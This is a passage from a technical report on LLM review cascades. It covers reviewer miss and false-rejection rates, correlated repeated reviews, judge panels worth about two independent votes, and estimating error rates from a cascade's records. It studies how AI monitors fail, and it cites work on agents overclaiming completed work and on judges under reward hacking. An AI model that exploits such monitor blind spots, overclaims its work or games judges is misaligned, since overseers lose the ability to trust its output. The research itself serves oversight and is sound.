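Lu and colleagues found that models from other families were usually the most useful reviewers. They measured a reviewer's gain as the accuracy of the answers it accepted minus the accuracy of all the worker's answers. In the running example, the gain is 92.3% − 80%, or 12.3 percentage points. A reviewer that accepts everything has a gain of zero. The gain was smaller when a model reviewed another model from its own family, and smallest when it reviewed itself. More capable reviewers accepted more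 wrong answers from their own family but slightly fewer from other families.

To test whether similarity was responsible, the researchers embedded each model's solutions and measured how close they were for 132 pairs of different models. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers from workers whose solutions resembled their own. This held both within and across model families, so whether the reviewer comes from a different family matters less than whether it solves problems differently. However, two strong models may write similar solutions because both are usually right, so part of the relationship could reflect the subtler errors of strong workers.

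Switching to a reviewer from another model family doesn't have to cost more if the new reviewer has the same price and writes verdicts of similar length. But the choice of model matters. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the best and worst arrangements that used a different model as the reviewer were 8.3 percentage points apart, compared with 6.9 for arrangements that used the same model. According to the paper, the two ranges shouldn't be compared directly because they cover different sets of conditions.

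A reviewer unfamiliar with the worker can also raise the false-rejection rate. The same paper counted 1,995 false complaints by reviewers that were different models from the worker, and classified 187 (9.4%) as caused by the reviewer's own training. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool specific to the worker didn't exist. The classification came from an unvalidated keyword search, so the share is approximate. An operator could probably avoid some of these complaints by telling the reviewer which tools the worker has.

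### Showing the reviewer the source

A reviewer can't compare an answer with a document it hasn't seen. Kumar and colleagues at Hosho describe an assistant that was asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that the retrieved passages didn't contain enough information. A judge that saw only this cautious answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When given the passages too, the same judge pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

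The researchers then tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims caught and the share of good claims accepted:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (*m* + *f*)/2

The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The false-rejection rate fell from 43% to 15%, which implies the miss rate fell from roughly 42% to 28%. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini, but the best and worst judges were only 0.022 apart without the document. For this task, an operator would do far better to pay for the extra input than for a better judge.

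Giving the reviewer the source can reduce false alarms even when it lets more errors through. On news summaries, a judge without the article caught 93% of the incorrect sentences but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it caught 84% and flagged 31%. If those rates applied to whole answers in the running example, the article would make the cascade much cheaper by halving the escalation rate, from 83% to 42%, but would raise the accepted-error rate from 1.4% to 3.1%.

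A judge can also perform poorly when the material is long. On summaries of long documents, access to the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Showing the judge less may help. In a separate test with retrieved passages, the judge saw only the three source sentences nearest each claim, which made up 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source, but its false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the judge had the full source but had to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint, it made only 2.88.

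For the 10,000-token job priced earlier, GPT-6.2 Sol's review cost 2.6 cents, of which reading the input again added 2 cents. Reading only 11% of the input would add about 0.2 cents, plus the cost of finding the right sentences.

A reviewer that has the source doesn't need to be a large model. Kumar and colleagues also tested a small entailment model, which only judges whether one statement follows from another. In one test, it found 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for the language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which reword their source, it did little better than chance.

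An example of a good answer is a poor substitute for the source when many answers would be acceptable. On the news summaries, the judge flagged 31% of correct sentences when given the article alone and 70% when also given a correct human-written summary. It seems to have flagged facts because that summary left them out. A cascade that compares the worker's summary with a second model's summary may well have the same problem. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer.

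### Checks a program can run

Lu and colleagues found that language models were more useful as reviewers on puzzles and mathematics than on factual questions. A completed Sudoku grid is right if it follows the rules, whatever reasoning produced it, and a program can check that without sharing any of the worker's misconceptions. Checking a grid also takes much less work than solving the puzzle, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it.

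Software tests usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose the worker writes 200 faulty programs and the tests exercise the faulty behaviour in 150 of them. The other 50 pass, so the miss rate is 25%, and using a better fallback model or a different reviewer family doesn't fix those 50. Running the tests normally costs little compared with a call to a large model, but somebody has to write them.

Few published studies measure how much tests lower a cascade's miss rate or what the tests cost to write. The closest is an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which models revised their own answers. The answers had to meet requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit, and the first versions met 84% of them. Revised answers met 90% when the program gave the models an exact list of the failures, and 87% when the models were simply told to revise, so the list added about three points.

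When the feedback came from a language model that hadn't seen the requirements, the revised answers met only 70% of them. Some cascades pass the reviewer's comments to the fallback model along with the rejected answer. The fallback model may not follow bad advice as readily as the models in this experiment did, but an operator should probably not pass on comments from a reviewer that hasn't seen the full task.

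## Does adding more reviews help?

An operator whose reviewer misses 30% of the worker's errors could run the review twice and accept an answer only if it passes both times. If the two reviews make independent mistakes, they both miss only 9% of the errors. If the second review always repeats the first, the miss rate stays at 30% and the operator pays twice as much for reviewing. With real reviews, the miss rate falls between these two figures.

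### Independent reviews multiply the odds

In the running example, 800 of the worker's 1,000 answers are right and 200 are wrong, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. The reviewer accepts 720 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones, so the odds among accepted answers are 12 to 1. The review triples the odds because the reviewer accepts right answers at three times the rate of wrong ones (90% against 30%).

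Bayes' rule gives the same result for any reviewer. An answer is both right and accepted with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*), and both wrong and accepted with probability *qm*. Dividing the first by the second gives:

odds after acceptance = [(1 − *q*)/*q*] × [(1 − *f*)/*m*]

Now suppose that a second review's verdict depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on the first verdict. The acceptance rates are then the same for the answers that passed the first review, so a second acceptance triples the odds again, to 36 to 1. After *k* reviews that all accept:

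odds = [(1 − *q*)/*q*] × [(1 − *f*)/*m*]^*k*

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives an example in which the worker is right 55% of the time and each review accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by four, so fewer than one in 1,000 answers that pass five reviews is wrong. But only about a third of the right answers pass all five (0.8⁵ = 0.33). In a cascade, the other two-thirds of the right answers would go to the fallback model.

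Independent reviews are also hard to get. Aksu proves that a group of reviewers working from the same evidence can't be more reliable than the best possible decision based on that evidence. Another review helps most when it adds new evidence, such as a source document or a test result.

### The same model mostly repeats its verdict

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times per prompt, with its randomness setting at zero. All ten verdicts matched on 80% of the prompts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge, in 774 cases, whether an AI agent's report admitted that the agent had left part of its work undone. Each case received eight verdicts, which were unanimous in 705 cases (91.1%).

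For comparison, if eight independent reviews each had a 30% chance of missing a wrong answer, they would be unanimous on only about 6% of wrong answers. Neither experiment tested a yes-or-no review of a worker's answer, and unanimous verdicts can still be wrong. But the results suggest that a verdict depends much more on the item being reviewed than on chance.

### Surviving errors are harder to catch

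In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Jiangang Han drops the assumption that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. Each wrong answer has its own chance *z* of passing a review, and repeated reviews of that answer are independent. All *k* reviews accept it with probability *z*^*k*, so across all the worker's wrong answers:

chance that *k* reviews all accept = average of *z*^*k*

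Statisticians call this average the *k*-th moment of the distribution of *z*. The first moment is the miss rate *m*, and the second is *m*² plus the variance of *z*, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula for two programs. Two reviews therefore let through more than *m*² of the errors unless all errors are equally hard to catch.

Suppose that 150 of the 200 wrong answers in the running example contain obvious mistakes, which the reviewer accepts 10% of the time, and 50 contain subtle ones, which it accepts 90% of the time. In the first review, it accepts 15 answers with obvious mistakes and 45 with subtle ones, a miss rate of 30%. In the second, it sees only those 60 wrong answers and accepts about 42, a miss rate of 70%. The miss rate rises because the first review has already caught most of the obvious mistakes, not because the reviewer has become worse.

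The amount of variation can be expressed as the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer:

correlation = variance of *z* / [*m*(1 − *m*)]

A correlation of zero means the verdicts are independent, and a correlation of one means the second always repeats the first. Han works through a case with a miss rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.3, in which half of the worker's answers are right and no right answer is rejected. In this case *z* follows a beta distribution, one of a standard family of curves between 0 and 1, and the mean and the correlation determine which curve it is. The last column of the table is calculated from the same distribution.

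| Reviews, all accepting | Wrong among accepted, if independent | Wrong among accepted, correlation 0.3 | Miss rate of the last review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 30% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 51% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% | 62% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 86% |

After five reviews, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% predicted if reviews were independent. After ten, the error rate is about 3,000 times the prediction. An operator who measured one review and extrapolated would therefore underestimate the error rate by a larger factor with each added review.

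If *ρ* is the correlation, the miss rate of the next review after *j* acceptances is:

[*m*(1 − *ρ*) + *jρ*] / [1 − *ρ* + *jρ*]

This approaches 100% as *j* grows, so each extra review removes a smaller share of the remaining errors. With these numbers, doubling an already large number of reviews cuts the share of wrong answers to about a third of its previous value. If the reviews were independent, doubling them would roughly square that share, for example from 1% to 0.01%.

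### Errors the reviewer never catches

In the beta model, enough reviews would eventually catch every error. But errors in the reviewer's blind spot pass every time (*z* = 1). For *k* reviews, the earlier formula that split the miss rate into a blind share and a remainder becomes:

chance that *k* reviews all accept = blind share + (1 − blind share) × average of *z*^*k* over the other errors

The second term shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, but the first stays the same. With no false rejections, the share of accepted answers that are right can't exceed:

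(1 − *q*) / [(1 − *q*) + *q* × blind share]

If half the answers are right and the review misses the same 10% of the wrong ones every time, repeating it can raise the accuracy of the accepted answers to at most 0.5/0.55, or 91%. An operator who needs 95% can't reach that by repeating this review.

The same limit applies to the odds. Repeated reviews, however many, can multiply them by at most 1 divided by the blind share, which is 10 here. One review by a reviewer with a 30% miss rate and no false rejections multiplies the odds by 3.3. Two independent reviews would multiply them by 11, which is more than any number of repeated reviews could.

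A few reviews can bring the miss rate close to its lower limit, which is the share of errors the reviewer cannot see. In the earlier example, a reviewer with a 30% miss rate was blind to 10% of errors and had a 22% chance of overlooking each of the others. Two reviews would lower that miss rate to 14% and three to 11%. A fourth could lower it by at most one more percentage point.

### Estimating the correlation

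Han proposes a simple measurement. The operator collects answers from the worker that are known to be wrong and runs the review twice on each. The share of all verdicts that accept gives *m*, and the share of answers accepted both times gives the second moment. Then:

correlation = (share accepted twice − *m*²) / [*m*(1 − *m*)]

In the example with obvious and subtle errors, 42 of the 200 wrong answers, or 21%, pass both reviews, so the correlation is (0.21 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.57. More reviews are a cheap way to catch errors if the correlation is low. If it is high, Han advises spending the money on a different kind of reviewer or a check with a tool.

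The wrong answers must come from the worker, because a reviewer may catch planted mistakes much more easily. They must also be labelled, because judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are identical to those for an answer that really is that much better.

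Collecting enough errors to label can take many queries. In Han's simulation, two verdicts on each of 4,000 wrong answers gave an estimated correlation of 0.274, compared with a true value of 0.30. A worker that is wrong 20% of the time would have to answer about 20,000 queries to produce that many errors. With 200 wrong answers, the 95% margin of error would be roughly ±0.14, still small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.6.

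The limit on what repeated review can achieve is much harder to estimate, because it depends on whether the reviewer always accepts the hardest errors or occasionally rejects them. Han simulated two cases that differed only in the hardest 10% of errors. In one, the reviewer accepted these errors every time, so at most 91% of accepted answers could be right. In the other, it accepted them 97% of the time, so that share could reach 100% with enough reviews. With five verdicts per error, the two cases produced almost the same data, because an error that passes 97% of the time will pass five reviews in a row 86% of the time. It took 50 verdicts per error to tell the cases apart.

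An operator who plans only a few reviews can measure their combined miss rate directly, without knowing the limit or assuming a beta distribution. For three reviews, it is the fraction of labelled errors that all three accept.

Han tested the theory only on synthetic data. A curve fitted to eight simulated verdicts per error predicted that 95.4% of accepted answers would be right after five reviews, and the true figure was 95.3%. But the simulated data came from the same kind of model that the estimator assumes, so the test shows that the estimator works when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real reviewers. Treating verdicts as independent once *z* is known is reasonable for repeated calls to one model, but less so for a panel of different models, where a wrong answer's chance of passing varies by reviewer.

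### When more reviews lower the share of right answers

So far, Han's reviewer has accepted every right answer. Real reviewers reject some, and right answers, like wrong ones, can vary in how easily they pass. In Han's second example, half of the worker's answers are right. On average, one review accepts 67% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Almost no right answer is certain to pass, but a few wrong answers nearly always do.

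| Reviews, all accepting | Right among accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% |
| 3 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 75.1% |
| 20 | 62.3% |

The share of accepted answers that are right rises through the fifth review and then falls. The fifth review accepts 75% of the right answers it receives and 74% of the wrong ones, so it still helps slightly. The sixth accepts 76% of the remaining right answers and 78% of the remaining wrong ones. The only wrong answers left are ones that nearly always pass, so each further review removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

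This reversal happens only after the reviews have rejected most of the right answers. Only 18% of the right answers pass five reviews, and about 1% pass twenty. Few operators would use that many reviews, because they would be escalating almost everything to the stronger model.

If every review must accept an answer, adding a review can't raise the accepted-error rate. The extra review can only remove answers from the accepted group, so the number of wrong answers in the group falls or stays the same. The share of wrong answers in the group can still rise as the group shrinks.

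In Han's example, applied to 1,000 queries, going from five reviews to ten lowers accepted wrong answers from about 25 to 9 and accepted right answers from 91 to 28. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 21% to 25%, but the accepted-error rate, measured over all queries, falls from 2.5% to 0.9%.

The operator pays for the extra reviews and for about 78 more calls to the fallback model, 63 of them for answers that were already right. The fallback model will get some of those 63 wrong. If it fixes 70% of the 15 newly caught errors, the delivered error rate rises only if it gets more than about 17% of the 63 wrong. In the running example, it is wrong on 1% of the queries the worker gets right, but its error rate could be higher on the 63 because right answers that fail a late review may belong to harder queries.

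### Extra reviews in the running example

The next table shows the effect of adding reviews to the original cascade. It assumes a correlation of 0.3 between repeated verdicts, for both right and wrong answers, and keeps the fallback model's error rates fixed. The reviews run one after another and stop at the first rejection.

| Reviews | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Cost per query | Delivered error rate |
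|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 80 | 3.7 | 10.3% |
| 2 | 31 | 130 | 4.9 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 19 | 166 | 5.7 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 216 | 6.9 | 6.9% |

The second review costs about 59 units for each delivered error it avoids, and the third costs about 107. If a wrong answer does 100 units of damage, the operator should stop at two reviews. Most of the extra cost comes from fallback calls, so a cheaper review would change these figures only a little.

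Using three reviews costs as much as using the high threshold in the earlier table and gives almost the same error rate, because requiring more acceptances in effect makes the same reviewer stricter. The better reviewer in that table performs as well at a lower cost.

### Majority votes and all-must-accept rules

An operator with several verdicts can combine them in other ways. With three independent reviews, each with the running example's 30% miss rate and 10% false-rejection rate, the choice of rule makes a large difference:

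| Rule for accepting | Miss rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three accept | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| At least two accept | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| At least one accepts | 65.7% | 0.1% |

A majority vote mainly reduces false rejections, and it does even less about misses when errors differ in difficulty. In the earlier example of 150 obvious and 50 subtle errors, each review accepts a subtle error 90% of the time, so a large panel will almost always accept it by majority. Adding more votes therefore lowers the miss rate from 30% to no less than 25%. Requiring ten reviews to accept unanimously would lower it to about 9%, but would cause more false rejections.

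Aksu proves the general result for voters who share causes of error. As the panel grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that shared circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Adding votes therefore averages out chance mistakes, but not mistakes that shared circumstances lead most voters to make.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares majority voting among reviews of a mathematical proof with a rule that rejects the proof if any review reports an error. On 300 graded olympiad-level solutions, adding reviews made almost no difference under majority voting, but with the stricter rule it kept improving a combined score for catching wrong proofs and accepting right ones.

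Huang and colleagues did better still by first reviewing the whole proof and then concentrating on smaller and smaller parts of it. With GPT-5-mini as the reviewer, their figures imply that this cut the miss rate from about 33% to 16%, while the false-rejection rate rose from 8% to 14%. They read 20 of the false rejections and judged that ten identified a serious error the human graders had missed, six concerned minor flaws, and four were baseless. For a smaller reviewer, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were baseless, so the strict rule suits a reviewer that rarely invents errors.

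### Nine judges, about two votes

A panel of different models might do better than one model asked repeatedly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators chose.

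Kohli converts the correlation between the judges' errors into an effective number of independent votes. If *k* judges have equally variable errors and an average correlation of *r* between pairs, the variance of their average error is [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/*k* times that of a single judge. With *n* independent judges, it would be 1/*n* times. Setting the two equal gives:

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

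The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96. At the same average correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 independent votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The judges were unanimous on 319 items. They were correct on 290 of these and chose the same wrong label on the other 29. A cascade that accepted only unanimous answers would therefore have been wrong on 9.1% of them.

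The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In three further tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. An operator would need labelled examples to know which judge was best, but buying those labels might be a better use of money than adding eight more judges. Methods that gave some judges more weight did little better than a simple majority.

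Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. The average correlation was only 0.047 higher within families than across them, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the seven judges were worth 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. A different type of judge may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch found that across all of Jev's errors, not only the most confident ones, language models repeated the wrong grade 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected on six of the seven graded test sets.

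Kohli's "correct" label was sometimes only the annotators' most common opinion, and part of the correlation may come from items on which people disagreed. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth more, at 2.67 votes, but still far fewer than nine. The models are also older than those an operator would choose in late 2026, and comparing sentences is a narrower task than reviewing a worker's reasoning.

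The figure of about two votes measures how well averaging reduces error, so it doesn't directly apply to an all-must-accept rule. The nine judges were wrong on 32% of items on average, and two independent judges with that error rate would both be wrong on about 10%. All nine were wrong together on 5.1%. The later judges caught some errors, but far fewer than independent judges would have.

### Asking about a specific error

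Extra calls may help more if each has a different task. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each proof as a set of self-contained steps and then check the steps separately. They ran this procedure up to eight times and rejected a proof if any run found an error. On competition problems, it found about 90% of the faulty steps, which was no more than repeated direct review found, but it raised fewer false alarms. On long research papers, it also found more of the known errors.

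*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) splits the review into two steps. One call searches part of a solution for possible errors, and other calls then check whether a suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The idea is that finding an error requires searching the whole argument, but confirming it only requires checking a single claim.

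They compared this with asking the same model to judge the whole solution several times and rejecting it if enough of the verdicts were negative. The table shows miss rates for the open model gpt-oss-120b with the false-rejection rate capped at 5%.

| Problems | 16 verdicts on the whole solution | Search, then check each suspected error |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 62% | 30% |
| Hard2Verify (competition proofs) | 31% | 15% |
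| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 64% | 42% |

Results stopped improving as the number of repeated verdicts grew towards 64. The two-part review also did better than repeated verdicts on the research problems when both methods used the same number of tokens. Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds for both methods using the test data, so an operator should expect somewhat worse results from either.

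The method is meant to save the time of human experts, who cost far more than a model call. It uses up to seven searches per solution and 16 checks for each suspected error. At the running example's price of 0.5 units per review, seven searches and the checks on one suspected error would cost 11.5 units, more than having the fallback model redo the work.

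## What do the cascade's own records reveal about its error rate?

A cascade's records show how many queries it escalates, what scores the reviewer gives, what the calls cost and what the fallback model answers. An operator can collect all of this without knowing any of the correct answers. Even a steady escalation rate and high review scores are compatible with almost any number of accepted errors.

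| Record | What it determines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Caught errors plus false rejections, *q*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *q*)*f* | How the total divides between the two, and how many accepted answers are wrong |
| Cost | How many calls and tokens the cascade used | Every error rate |
| Review scores | How many answers a different threshold would escalate | Whether answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time |
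| Fallback model's disagreement with rejected answers | A minimum for the two models' combined errors on those queries | Which model is wrong, and anything about accepted answers |

In the running example, suppose the worker and the fallback model give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. The fallback model's answer then differs from the worker's on about 116 of the 220 rejected queries. If each query has only one right answer, the two models made at least 116 errors between them. An operator who assumed the fallback model is always right would count 116 caught errors and 104 false rejections, but the real numbers are 140 and 80.

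### Two cascades with the same records

The next table compares the running example with a second invented cascade, which has a worse worker and a worse reviewer. Each handles 1,000 queries.

| | First cascade | Second cascade |
|---|---|---|
| *q*, *m*, *f* | 0.20, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.65, 0.133 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 140 | 140 |
| Right answers rejected | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 260 |
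| Right answers accepted | 720 | 520 |
| Fallback model's errors | 43 | 43 |
| Delivered error rate | 10.3% | 30.3% |

Both cascades escalate 22% of queries, at the same cost, and send the fallback model the same mix of right and wrong answers. If the fallback model behaves the same way in both, it also disagrees with the worker equally often. The reviewer could also give accepted answers the same average score in both cascades. A score of 0.92 would be accurate in the first, where 92% of accepted answers are right, but far too high in the second, where 67% are.

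These are two cases out of a continuous range. Let *A* be the accepted-error rate. Any value of *A* from 0 to 0.78 produces the same records if:

*q* = 0.14 + *A*  
*m* = *A*/(0.14 + *A*)  
*f* = 0.08/(0.86 − *A*)

The accepted-error rate can therefore be anywhere from zero to 78%, the accepted share. If the reviewer is better than chance, the upper limit falls only to about 50%.

A quality score that comes from the reviewer has the same defect. Rajput and colleagues had the reviewer mark every answer the cascade delivered, and used the share marked wrong as the score. As they repeatedly retrained the worker, the score stayed near 3% while the true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%. The score was low because the reviewer accepted the same worker answers it had accepted before, so only the fallback model's answers could count as errors. In a simulated cascade without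 retraining, the score was 4.8% and the true error rate was 33.4%.

### What an outside figure adds

Checking every rejected answer against the truth would give the exact split of 140 and 80, but the accepted-error rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 78%. Screening programmes have a similar gap in their data, because doctors usually confirm only positive results, as Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*.

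An estimate of *q* or *m* from outside the cascade's records narrows the range of possible accepted-error rates. If the operator knows that the second cascade's worker gets 400 queries wrong, at least 180 of those wrong answers must have been accepted, since the cascade escalated only 220 queries. The table shows the range when the operator knows the escalation rate and one or two other quantities.

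| Also known | First cascade | Second cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–78% | 0–78% |
| *q* | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| *m* | 0–9.4% | 0–40.9% |
| *q*, and which rejected answers were wrong | 6% | 26% |
| *m*, and which rejected answers were wrong | 6% | 26% |
| *m* and *f* | 6% | 26% |

The fifth row uses a simple formula:

accepted-error rate = caught errors × *m*/(1 − *m*)

The last row uses a correction from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of how many have a disease, and gave the adjustment for a test's error rates. In a cascade's terms, it is:

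*q* = (escalation rate − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*)

For the first cascade, this gives an error rate of (0.22 − 0.10)/0.60 = 0.20. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the share of answers a language-model judge accepts is biased in the same way. In both cascades the reviewer accepts 78% of the answers, but the worker is right 80% of the time in the first and 60% in the second.

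The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the operator of the second cascade used the first reviewer's rates, the formula would give *q* = 0.20 instead of 0.40. Kim and colleagues recommend using labelled data to measure a judge's errors separately for each model it judges. Where no such data exist, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting a range instead of a single number. In the school-maths tests described earlier, one reviewer's miss rate was 0.12 with the smallest worker and 0.55 with a larger one. An operator who knew only that *m* lay between those values, and that the reviewer had caught errors on 14% of queries, could put the accepted-error rate between 1.9% and 17.1%.

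### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Latent-class models estimate judges' error rates from the pattern of their verdicts, without any labels. The two classes are right and wrong answers, and they are called latent because nobody observes which class an answer belongs to.

Suppose two judges review the same answers, and their mistakes are independent once we know whether an answer is right. Then:

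chance that both accept = (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) + *qm*₁*m*₂

Similar formulas give the chances of the other three combinations of verdicts. The four chances add up to 100%, so the operator has only three independent observations for five unknowns: *q* and two error rates for each judge.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by applying both tests to two populations. If the disease is more common in one population but each test has the same error rates in both, there are six observations and six unknowns. For a cascade, the populations could be two kinds of query, one of which the worker gets wrong more often. Using three judges on a single population also works, with seven observations and seven unknowns. Either way, swapping "right" and "wrong" throughout gives a second solution that fits the data equally well, so the analyst has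 to assume that the tests are better than chance.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%, close to the model's estimates.

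The independence assumption was questionable even for Hui and Walter's tests. They considered it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of their tests measured a skin reaction on the arm, so a patient with a weak immune response might test negative on both. The culture results suggest that this didn't distort the estimates much. The assumption is more worrying for language models that have learned from much of the same text.

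### Shared mistakes that look like right answers

Suppose three judges each review 1,000 answers. In case A, 800 answers are right and 200 are wrong. Each judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, independently of the others.

In case B, only 600 answers are right. Another 200 contain a misconception that all three judges share, so each judge accepts them 90% of the time, the same rate as for right answers. The last 200 contain ordinary errors, which each judge accepts 30% of the time.

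| Judges accepting | Answers, in both cases | Right answers in case A | Right answers in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 589 | 583 | 437 |
| 2 | 232 | 194 | 146 |
| 1 | 110 | 22 | 16 |
| 0 | 69 | 1 | 1 |

The judges' verdicts are the same in both cases. A latent-class model that assumes independent errors finds a group of 800 answers that judges usually accept, which it labels "right", and a group of 200 that they usually reject. Its estimates are *q* = 0.20, *m* = 0.30 and *f* = 0.10. These are correct in case A, but in case B the true values of *q* and *m* are 0.40 and 0.60. Among the answers that all three judges accept, 0.9% are wrong in case A and 26% in case B.

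The model fits the verdicts perfectly in both cases, so a test of fit wouldn't expose the problem. Adding more judges with the same misconception wouldn't help either. If only some judges share a mistake, the model can treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy and underrate a judge who disagrees.

Real panels share tendencies like this. When all of Kohli's nine judges were wrong about how two sentences were related, about half of their wrong verdicts were "contradiction". Without human labels, their agreement would have looked like evidence that the sentences contradicted each other.

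### Newer methods for language-model judges

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested the independence assumption on repeated verdicts from the same model. Seven open models judged each answer ten times, in 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. The standard latent-class model underestimated *m* + *f* in every combination, with a median shortfall of 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the miss rate never contained the true value. The judges mostly repeated their own verdicts, and the latent-class model treated this consistency as evidence of accuracy.

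Their replacement gives each answer its own chance of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution, much as Han does for repeated reviews. It assumes that repeated verdicts are equally correlated for right and wrong answers, and that the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. It generally needs at least five verdicts per answer.

On the easier question set, the new intervals contained the true miss rate in 19 of 21 combinations, but they were 53 points wide on average, too wide to help an operator much. On the harder set, they contained the true rate in only 12 of 21. Seven of the nine failures came from tests in which the judges had no reference answer. In those tests, all seven models accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so the method's basic assumption was false. A cascade's reviewer normally has no reference answer either, though it may be more capable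 than these judges, which had at most 32 billion parameters and ran with extended reasoning off where possible.

Adding a few labels reduced the error much more than using the better model did. When the researchers supplied correct labels for 10% of the answers, the average error in the estimated share of right answers fell from 12 percentage points to 3 in the tests where judges were better than chance, and from 27 to 4 in the others. They chose the labelled answers to match the overall mix of right and wrong, so a random sample of the same size would do somewhat worse.

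*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combines scores from several judges and accounts for hidden influences besides quality, such as a shared preference for long answers. The method assumes that few judges depend directly on each other. One version also needs three groups of judges that are independent once quality and the hidden influences are known. On 12 benchmarks, the method reduced errors in the combined scores by up to 26.8%.

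By default, the version for continuous scores assumes that the strongest influence the judges share is quality. If a shared preference or misconception affects the scores more than quality does, the method will treat that as quality instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when this might happen.

The judges' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share, so an analyst who relaxes the assumption that their errors are independent has to make another assumption about how those errors are related. Medical statisticians have a similar difficulty. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, an analyst has to know which tests depend on each other to account for that dependence.

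### Checking accepted answers with the fallback model

An operator can also send a random sample of accepted answers to the fallback model and count how often it disagrees. Checking 5% of accepted answers would raise the running example's cost from 3.7 to about 4.1 units per query. Unlike the ordinary records, this check tells the two cascades apart:

| Per 780 accepted answers | First cascade | Second cascade |
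|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60 | 260 |
| Wrong answers the fallback model disagrees with | 49 | 213 |
| Right answers the fallback model disagrees with | 7 | 5 |
| Disagreement rate | 7.2% | 28.0% |
| True error rate | 7.7% | 33.3% |

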